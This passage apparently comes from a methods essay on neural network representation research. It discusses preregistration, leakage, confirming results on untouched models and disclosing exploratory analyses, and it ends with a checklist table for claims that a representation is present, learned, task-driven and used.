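A preregistered plan stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one works. For a network study, it would specify the task, target, readout, threshold, number of seeds, and what result would count against the claim.

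If valid analyses disagree, preregistering only one of them commits the researcher blindly to one of the answers. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore suggest preregistering the whole specification curve. Preregistration also does not prevent leakage, in which information about the right answer gets into the analysis, for example when related items appear in both the training and test data.

Preregistration also guarantees less in neural network research, because a researcher can privately train fifty networks before registering a plan for the fifty-first, whereas a psychologist who has not yet recruited participants cannot know the results. Confirming a result on untouched data or models is therefore more convincing than having registered the plan in advance.

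Retraining with new seeds is the easiest way to confirm a result, but it only rules out a lucky seed. The target could still be forcing the pattern on the units. A better test changes something the researcher did not tune, such as the architecture or dataset, or uses a model someone else trained later. The test data also have to stay unused until the test, because a researcher who keeps checking against the same data is again selecting the best of many attempts.

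Predictions are most informative when they are about something the researcher did not build in, as with the attractor models' predictions about grid cells during sleep. Researchers can also help check their own optimism by writing down, before running a sweep, which combinations of settings they expect to give positive results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran prediction markets on the share of teams that would support each hypothesis. The average forecast was 60% among people who had analysed the data and 69% among other researchers, but only one of the nine hypotheses had support from more than 37.1% of teams.

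Requiring all of this for exploratory work would do harm. A binding plan to label pieces as black or white would have ruled out the mine/theirs analysis of Othello-GPT, which came from exploration and became convincing through later tests.

Kamitani and Shirakawa would also leave researchers free to explore, but they ask them to label exploratory results as such and disclose how many analyses they tried. They acknowledge that researchers who do this may fare worse in peer review than those who disclose less, so journals would have to avoid penalising disclosure.

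### A checklist for the four claims

| Claim | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Readout, labels, threshold and held-out groups | The range of scores, beside what simple inputs alone predict |
| Learned | Seeds of trained and untrained networks with the same architecture and scale of initial weights | The gap between trained and untrained scores, in the units of the score |
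| Due to the task | Architecture, activation function, target, seed and the task itself | The share of runs with the representation, by choice and by pair of choices |
| Used | Which activity to change, what to replace it with and which inputs to test | Whether behaviour changed as predicted in advance, beside the effect of equally large changes elsewhere |
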